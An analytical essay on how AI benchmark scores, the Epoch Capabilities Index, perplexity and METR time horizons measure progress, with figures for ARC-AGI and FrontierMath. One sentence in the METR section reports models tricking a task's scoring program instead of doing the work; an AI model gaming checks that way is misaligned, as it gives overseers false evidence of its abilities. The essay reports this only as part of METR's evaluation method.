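Scores also depend on how a model is tested. Chollet and colleagues verified a program by the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly refine its own answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The score gain is nearly one unit of log-odds, equal to two or three months of average progress, from the same model. ARC Prize's annual competition, in which entrants submit their own systems, provides a separate series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the competition's private tasks rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. That is about 0.29 units a month, a little slower than the average for the leading commercial models.

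The average person scores well below 100% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, nine or ten people tried each task in one evaluation set, and about 4.8 of them solved it on average. The average human score was therefore 53% or lower, and the best AI systems passed that level in December 2025 without any visible change in the curve.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

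ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. For some months the best models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and around the start of June ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record rose to 7.8% and then to 30.2% during the summer, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts it at 62.7% by 3 September. From June to September the record's log-odds rose by 4.7, or about 1.5 units a month, four times the average rate on ARC-AGI-2. By November the record on the same setup was 81.2%, so progress had slowed to about 0.4 units a month.

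The test's design may explain some of the steep rise in scores. The levels of a game share rules, so an agent that works them out can gain several levels at once. Targeted training may also have contributed. Opus 5, the model that scored 30.2%, was the first of its line that Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the Witness results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Ning later agreed that there had been one, though it was far smaller than the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

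All of these ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a second harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the second. The difference is 3.7 units of log-odds, more than half of the entire rise on ARC-AGI-2 over 18 months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's best score on the second harness, 99.9%, with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage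 made the same comparison.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI tests models on 48 of them. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records a best score of 6.25%, or three problems, at the launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of the tier.

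The rise from 6.25% to 98% is again 6.6 units of log-odds, this time in 14 months. Progress on this test sped up, from about 0.28 units a month up to March 2026 to 0.73 a month from then to September, while progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed after March to a third of its earlier rate. The same few companies set the records on both tests, so one underlying trend in capability cannot explain both changes. At least one of the changes must come from the test itself or from what developers chose to work on.

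### Reading a chart of scores

Benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100% even when progress is steady, though people often take the flattening as a sign that AI progress is slowing. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose by 80 percentage points in the ten months to March 2026 and by 12.5 points in the next eight months. If its log-odds had kept rising at 0.37 a month, the later gain would still have been only 16 points, so most of the drop is due to the 100% limit. The log-odds show that progress on this test did slow somewhat, but the raw percentages exaggerate the slowdown. FrontierMath scores were rising faster than ever in the same months.

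The opposite mistake is to read the steep middle of the curve as acceleration. With αr at 0.37 a month, a score of 3% rises by about one percentage point a month and a score of 50% by about nine, even though capability grows at the same rate. Only an upward bend in the log-odds would be evidence of acceleration. FrontierMath has one, but it rests on a handful of scores from 48 problems. Scores on so few problems are noisy. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of those that OpenAI could see, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

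Scores near zero can mislead in a similar way, because very different levels of ability all look like failure. Scores of 0.3% and 3% are 2.3 units of log-odds apart, a gap that took about six months to cross at the average pace on ARC-AGI-2. In June 2025 ARC Prize called the results on that test "common and complete failure" and concluded that artificial general intelligence still needed new ideas. Less than six months later the best commercial model scored 37.6%. The conclusion may still have been right, since Chollet and colleagues credit much of the year's progress to new methods of iterative refinement. But no one could have predicted from a score of 3% how soon such methods would arrive.

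Fitting an exponential to a percentage fails more visibly. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 doubled about every 1.7 months. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early February 2026 and 200% around the start of April. The best score on 5 February was 69.2%. An exponential is a fair approximation below about 10%, where the factor 1 − s is close to 1, but applying a doubling time from that range to higher scores produces forecasts that are too high. The error rates that Farmer and Lafond measured for costs also cannot carry over to raw percentages, because their random walk allows a series to rise or fall by any factor, and a score of 60% cannot double.

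### Log-odds or the error rate

The usual remedy is to plot either the log-odds of the score or the logarithm of the error rate, 1 − s. The log-odds follow a straight line if capability grows steadily and the logistic formula holds. The logarithm of the error rate follows a straight line if each month of progress removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. This second plot resembles a cost curve, since errors can keep halving without reaching zero. It also suits someone who cares about reliability, because it shows a rise from 98% to 99% as a halving of failures.

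Near the top of the scale, the two plots agree because the logistic curve's error rate shrinks almost exponentially there. Lower down, they can show opposite trends in the same data. On ARC-AGI-2, log-odds rose by 0.47 a month from May to November 2025 and by 0.18 a month from March to November 2026, which suggests a slowdown. But the error rate fell from 97% to 62.4% in the first period, a pace that would halve it in ten months, and from 16.7% to 4.2% in the second, halving about every four months, which suggests a speed-up.

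Log-odds are the better choice for a series that starts near zero, because the error rate hardly changes when a score rises from 0.3% to 3%. An unknown ceiling is a problem for both plots, and both depend heavily on a few questions once scores are very high. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 has infinite log-odds and an error rate of zero, which has no logarithm. On the older ARC-AGI-1, five models from three companies have exactly the same score, 98.5%, which looks more like an effective ceiling than a coincidence in ability.

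### Forecasting with S-curves

Early evidence gave little support for smooth curves. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many quickly approached saturation, but performance was also prone to unforeseen bursts.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record scores on each of five language-model benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more gradually than it leaves its floor. Krakauer compared the fits using a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic curve scored best for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level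 science, with a ceiling of 92%. Straight lines scored best for two mathematics tests. The Gompertz curve scored best for HumanEval, a programming test, but its ceiling was 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

These fits provide little evidence about forecasting. Each uses seven to ten data points, the S-curves have four free parameters, and on MMLU the three curves fit about equally well. Krakauer also didn't run hindcasts, which were used to test the cost forecasts.

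There is a mathematical reason to distrust ceilings estimated early. While scores are far below the ceiling u, and guessing earns nothing, the formula is close to

s ≈ u · e^(α(C − D)),

so doubling u has the same effect as making the test easier by ln 2/α. The data cannot separate the two until the curve begins to bend. Wagenvoort and colleagues faced this problem with the adoption of technologies, whose eventual level is unknown in advance. Benchmarks are easier in one respect, because a forecaster can fix the ceiling at or just below 100% and has only to estimate the slope and the timing.

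Even then, forecasts can be far off. A straight line in log-odds through the ARC-AGI-2 scores of May 2025 and March 2026 would have predicted 99.8% for November 2026. The actual score was 95.8%, only four points lower but with about 18 times as many wrong answers. For FrontierMath, a line through the scores of July 2025 and March 2026 would have predicted about 77% for September 2026, when the score was 98%. Because the method was too high in one case and too low in the other, no simple correction would have fixed both forecasts.

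Human forecasters did worse on FrontierMath. In February 2026, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. In May, after GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% was published, the market still gave 4%, and traders thought 60% to 70% was the most likely range. The straight line in log-odds would have reached about 90% by the end of December. This is one market and one test, but the traders' forecast resembles what you would get by extending the percentages instead of the log-odds.

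### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues offer the most systematic recent measurement of saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, e^(−R²), is near 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but the difference was not statistically significant.

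The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of 29. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the top and fifth models score 95% and 93% on a test of 10,000 questions. Their method gives an index of 0.70, just enough for high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives almost zero. When they switched to the ordinary formula, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index can also be high when all the leading models do equally badly, and the test may then become informative again, as ARC-AGI-2 did after June 2025.

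Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the tests that had not saturated despite long exposure, and suggest that careful design by experts helps tests resist saturation. That resistance did not last through 2026. ARC-AGI-2 scores passed 90% within about a year and a half of its launch, and FrontierMath Tier 4 scores reached 98% in 14 months. On ARC-AGI-3, a leading model scored 99.9% after six months with the more generous harness. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027.

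Shorter lifetimes need not mean faster progress, since scores on a newer test may rise more steeply with capability. But they limit how much any single benchmark can contribute to a long-run trend. At their average pace, scores on ARC-AGI-2 took about a year to rise from 10% to 90%, which is the interval between neighbouring points in most of the cost series that Farmer and Lafond used. A record of AI capability as long as theirs would have to join dozens of such tests end to end, on a scale where a unit of progress means the same thing in each.

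## When a doubling time means something without a physical unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to join many benchmarks into one long record. Its points have no physical unit, so it is unclear what a growth rate measured in them means. Psychologists have argued over the same problem with test scores since the 1940s.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying measurement scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information. Temperature can be measured on each kind of scale.

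| Scale | Permitted change | What survives the change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Calling three baths A, B and C |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | Coding cold, warm and hot as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 5, 100 |
| Interval | y = ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and ratios of differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | y = ax, with a > 0 | All of these and ratios of values | Kelvin |

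A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the Celsius reading. In Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%, and in kelvin it is from 283 to 293, an increase of 3.5%. Only the kelvin figure is a physical ratio, because only the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. On all three scales, however, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25.

### Why a doubling time needs a ratio scale

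Suppose that x grows exponentially with doubling time d, so that x(t+d) = 2x(t) at every time t. Multiplying the scale by a gives ax(t+d) = 2ax(t), and the doubling time is unchanged. But if we also move the zero, so that y = ax + b, then

y(t+d) = 2ax(t) + b = 2y(t) − b,

and y no longer doubles in time d unless b is zero. Take a series that doubles every year, 1, 2, 4, 8, and add 10 to each value. The new series, 11, 12, 14, 18, needs 3.6 years for its first doubling and only 1.5 years for its second.

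The yearly gains are still 1, 2 and 4, because b cancels when we subtract one value from another. An interval scale can therefore show that gains are doubling, that progress follows a straight line, or that its speed has doubled, but not that the quantity itself has doubled.

On an ordinal scale the shape of the curve is arbitrary as well. If x grows exponentially, its logarithm preserves the order of all the values and grows linearly. In the other direction, if x = x₀ + rt grows linearly, then

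y = 2^(kx) = 2^(kx₀) · 2^(krt)

has the same order and grows exponentially with doubling time 1/(kr). By choosing k we can produce any doubling time we like. For a measure that only ranks AI systems, "capability is growing linearly" and "capability doubles every seven months" are two descriptions of the same data.

An intermediate case arises when someone converts an interval scale C to e^C, which has a natural zero. Replacing C by aC + b turns e^C into e^b · (e^C)^a. Exponential growth remains exponential, but its doubling time is divided by a, so the doubling time depends on the unit chosen for C. Giving it a meaning requires information from outside the index.

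### How the ECI joins its benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty D and slope α. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the values of the 253 free parameters that best reproduce those scores.

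Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model P scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The hard test is then two units more difficult. Model O took only the easy test and scored 12%, so it is two units below P. Model Q took only the hard test and scored 50%, so it is two units above P. The method therefore places O and Q four units apart, although they never took the same test.

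The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities without using release dates, so their method did not impose the linear trend.

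Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score went from about 2.7 to 150 without any change in the model. The two anchors imply a conversion of roughly ECI = 87 + 23.8C, which puts GPT-4 at 125. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the old scale and 20% higher on the new one. At 0.55 old-scale units a year, GPT-5's score would take 4.8 years to double on the old scale and 11.5 years on the new one. Both doubling times depend on the choice of scale, so neither measures anything about AI. The conversion preserves comparisons of gaps. On both scales, GPT-5 is five times as far above GPT-4 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet is.

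### Where the intervals come from

The ECI is an interval scale at best, because its zero and unit are arbitrary. Whether its intervals are meaningful depends on the assumption that scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. On a test with slope 1, one unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, and another raises it from 73% to 88%. We cannot tell from the scores alone that these are equal steps in ability.

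If we relabel every capability C as C′ = h(C), where h is any strictly increasing function, and replace each benchmark's curve, σ(α(C − D)), with σ(α(h⁻¹(C′) − D)), the predicted scores stay the same. The relabelled model therefore fits the data as well as the original. The only reason to prefer the original is that its curves are logistic, and a relabelling keeps them logistic only if it is linear, C′ = aC + b. The intervals between capabilities, unlike their ranking, therefore depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve.

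Ho and colleagues also tried fitting the scores with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. But they imply different capability gaps between the same scores. On a single test, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90% under the logistic curve, which uses log-odds, but less than a quarter as large under the straight line. The difference should be smaller for the index as a whole, because models near the top of one benchmark are often in the middle of another.

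### The case against reading growth from the index

Sceptics accept that the index ranks models reasonably well, but deny that its slope measures the speed of progress. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Claims about speed and acceleration need equal intervals, and claims about doubling also need a true zero.
2. Benchmark scores alone show which model is better, but not by how much.
3. The index gets its intervals by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch.
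4. Benchmarks change along with the models, because designers build new tests to separate the best current systems.
5. Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions may have a curved relation to the abilities that people care about.
6. A straight line or a bend in the index may therefore come from the tests or the scale rather than from AI.

Tests change along with the models. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* includes scores showing that some newer tests also separate models more sharply. On GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems, scores rise from 11% for LLaMA-7B to 92% for GPT-4, whose ECI is 30 points higher. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems from December 2024, they rise from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for GPT-5, whose ECI is 20 points higher. Both rises are about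 4.5 units of log-odds, so the log-odds rise about one and a half times as fast per ECI point on the newer test.

A steeper test causes no problem if the curves really are logistic. Scores from models that have taken both an old test and a new one show how gains on the two compare, and the fit gives the new test a larger α. If the curves have different shapes, the conversion between tests becomes unreliable, because the fit estimates it from one part of a curve and applies it to another.

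Suppose there are three models, each two units more capable than the last, and an old test correctly measures the first step as two units. A new test has four options per question, and the models know 12%, 50% and 88% of the answers and guess the rest. They score 34%, 62.5% and 91%, so the log-odds of their scores rise by 1.18 and then by 1.81. If the old test is used to convert these into units, 1.18 counts as two units and 1.81 counts as 3.1. Steady progress then looks like an acceleration of more than 50%. Epoch AI can correct for guessing when it knows the guessing rate, but an uneven spread of question difficulty distorts the curve in a similar way and is harder to detect.

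The index also depends on which skills its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from the index on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. If new benchmarks concentrate on the skills developers are training, the index will rise faster even if other skills keep improving at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived later that year, as did many new tests that reward reasoning. Because of this timing, the index alone cannot distinguish faster progress from a change in the tests, though the acceleration may be real.

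### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is to build a scale with a stronger claim to equal intervals. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives every question the same slope. With α = 1, the formula becomes

p/(1 − p) = e^C / e^D.

Raising C by ln 2, or about 0.69, now doubles the odds of success on every question, however hard. The quantity e^C has a true zero and a meaningful doubling time, much as a difference in chess ratings translates into odds of winning. The ECI lacks this property because its slopes differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, a slope of 0.08 per point and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A ten-point gain in ECI therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

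Building a Rasch scale for AI would require questions with nearly equal slopes, which would mean discarding many existing tests. The scale would also not settle the fifth premise. Doubling the odds of answering a mathematics question correctly is a precisely defined improvement, but a mathematician who achieves it is not obviously twice as good at mathematics.

Other defenders of the index point out that it agrees with other measures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. On a common scale, the best models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the other index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far academic evaluations trail the best models, finds that two of its main results keep the same direction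 when another index replaces the ECI.

This is good evidence that the ranking is sound, but weaker evidence about the intervals. Two measures with a correlation of 0.95 could still differ considerably in shape. Over the range from 0 to 1, for example, x and x² have a correlation of 0.97, although x rises at a constant rate and x² starts flat and steepens.

Comparing trends is more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests, but not an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limit of five attempts, without outside tools, may explain the exception, and notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures are not independent, since all concentrate on mathematics and programming,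 and the mathematics index shares several tests with the ECI. Their agreement makes a real acceleration in those fields more likely, but provides little evidence about other fields.

Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale has a roughly linear relation to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. The fitted conversion, with h in minutes, is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

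The conversion gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's own estimate. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of C, or 4.5 ECI points, so the same progress appears as a straight line on the index and as an exponential in minutes. The conversion gives the index an external unit, but only if task length is a good measure of what one wants to know.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that absolute values have no meaning by themselves and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. These claims are appropriate for an interval scale, and they rule out doubling times. But calling equal jumps equally impressive restates the assumption of equal intervals without testing it.

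A better defence is that the index's predictions do not depend on its labels. A score of 150 corresponds to particular expected results on OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and relabelling the scale would not change those results. The labels do matter when someone extrapolates a straight line, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Forecasters can choose between scales by hindcasting. If straight lines in ECI predict later benchmark scores better than straight lines in some transformed index, that is a practical reason to use ECI points, whether or not they measure equal amounts of ability. Ho and colleagues ran one such check, from September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated the following year's progress, but one forecast is too few to decide which scale to use.

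### Prediction loss and perplexity

One AI measure has a natural unit. Language models learn in a first stage, called pretraining, by predicting the next token in a text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Loss is measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Zero loss means perfect prediction, so loss is on a ratio scale. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

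In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for setting limits on AI development. Companies would agree not to pass a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reports his argument that benchmarks of particular skills soon lose their usefulness, while perplexity has stayed informative. Pachocki did not specify the level or the milestone.

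According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of 37% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. This difference compounds with each token, so the later model is about ten billion times as likely to produce the whole of a typical 100-token passage.

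Loss fell by 23% between those two points, but that percentage is hard to interpret. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss, and nobody knows exactly how much. If this minimum is 0.5, the avoidable loss fell from 0.49 to 0.26, or by about half. If it is 0.7, the avoidable loss fell from 0.29 to 0.06, or by about four fifths. The halving time of avoidable loss therefore depends on an unknown minimum, even though loss has a natural unit.

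Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. The other objections, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are that developers could shift the figure by changing how they train or test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

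Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how far loss and problem-solving can diverge. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss is a ratio scale for prediction, but it does not reliably rank models by capability when their later training differs.

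Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a constant perplexity, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

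These objections concern perplexity as a measure of finished models. Perplexity may still be better than training compute for setting limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it, arguing that much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations does not capture.

### AI "5000 times more capable"

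In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the doubling time of METR's time horizons to AI capability. They extend the horizons at 80% reliability, which double about every seven months, and conclude that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years at that pace, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. But the 5,000 is a ratio of task lengths. Ho and colleagues published a conversion that lets us express the same forecast in other units, if we assume that horizons at 50% and 80% reliability grow at the same rate and that the conversion holds far beyond the data it is based on.

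| Quantity | 2030 system relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Length of task | 5,000 times |
| Capability on Ho and colleagues' original scale | 2.4 times |
| ECI score | 1.4 times |
| Odds of success on a WeirdML task | about 80 times |
| Odds of success on an ARC-AGI task | about 100,000 times |

All five rows describe the same hypothetical system. The ratios for the original scale and the ECI are meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary zero. The other three ratios are meaningful, but each measures something different, and there is no more reason to treat one as the ratio of capability itself than either of the others.

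O'Neill and colleagues point out that in exponential growth each doubling adds as much as all previous history. If time horizon were literally capability, the last seven months before the forecast date would, oddly, add as much capability as the whole history of AI up to then. On the ECI, those months would add the same four or five points as any other seven months on the trend. The forecast is identical, so the difference comes from the choice of scale.

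The forecast is more useful when kept in its own unit. Multiplying GPT-4's four-minute horizon at 50% reliability by 5,000 gives about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. A reader can ask whether an AI system could plausibly complete two-month software projects half the time by 2030, and what that would change. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

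### The same objection to transistors

Much of this criticism also applies to technology. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful, and often not twice as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, which multiplies it by more than 30 billion. Few people would call a modern computer 30 billion times as useful per dollar as one from the 1960s. The same problem arises with AI. The paper concludes that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

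Even in physical units, a doubling time depends on what is measured. If the number of transistors on a fixed area doubles every two years, the width of each transistor halves every four years, because the number is inversely proportional to the square of the width. Whether AI is improving "faster than Moore's law" therefore depends partly on which quantity is measured for each technology. O'Neill and colleagues make such a comparison between the doubling times of several AI metrics and that of transistor counts.

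Transistor counts and dollar prices still differ from ECI scores because they can be added. Two chips with a billion transistors each have two billion between them, but two AI systems with an ECI of 75 do not combine into one with 150. Ratios of transistor counts or prices therefore have a meaning that does not depend on a statistical model. Past measurements are also more stable. A solar module's 1980 price stays fixed apart from adjustments for inflation, whereas Epoch AI notes that a model's ECI can shift when results for other models arrive.

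The historical forecasts were also narrower. Farmer and Lafond predicted the cost of a solar module, which matters directly to a buyer, without having to predict how useful the electricity would be. Forecasts of AI prices, or of the length of METR's tasks that a model can complete, are similarly narrow as long as they remain forecasts of those quantities. Forecasts of "capability" are broader than any that were tested against the cost records.

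The historical error rates may still apply to a metric that has no physical unit. Farmer and Lafond's formula describes forecast errors in log cost, divided by the volatility of the series. Multiplying a series by a and adding b multiplies its drift, volatility and forecast errors by a, so the normalised errors do not change. We could therefore apply the same formula directly to ECI points, without taking logarithms or using a doubling time. The formula needs a scale whose intervals stay the same when new benchmarks replace old ones, and a series that behaves like a random walk with steady drift on that scale.

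## What a doubling of the task time horizon measures

METR measures its time horizon in minutes, which have a true zero, so the objection to doubling times on the ECI does not apply to task lengths themselves. It is less clear whether each doubling represents the same amount of improvement, and how much the answer depends on the tasks METR chose and the people it timed.

### How METR estimates a horizon

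*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. According to METR's blog post of the same title, METR used task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the individual steps.

The task set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from single steps that take seconds to projects of about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid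 measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

The AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits its logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β).

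*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which are 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Under this formula, doubling h multiplies the odds of success on a fixed task by 2^β, which is about 1.75 for a β of 0.81. If the old model completed a task half the time, the new model completes it 64% of the time. The odds change by the same factor on every task only if β is the same for both models. METR originally estimated a separate β for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared value predicted new results better on 11 of 12 measures.

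METR times tasks using only successful human attempts. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because it excludes people who worked for hours and failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by another 14%.

### The estimates since 2019

METR's January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The table compares the old and new estimates for some of the leading models. METR did not retest the three oldest models.

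| Model | Released | Original horizon | Revised horizon | 95% interval of the revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
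| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The revision left the long-run doubling time from the original March 2025 study at 196 days, or about seven months, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the first three models. It shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original estimates and 91-fold on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

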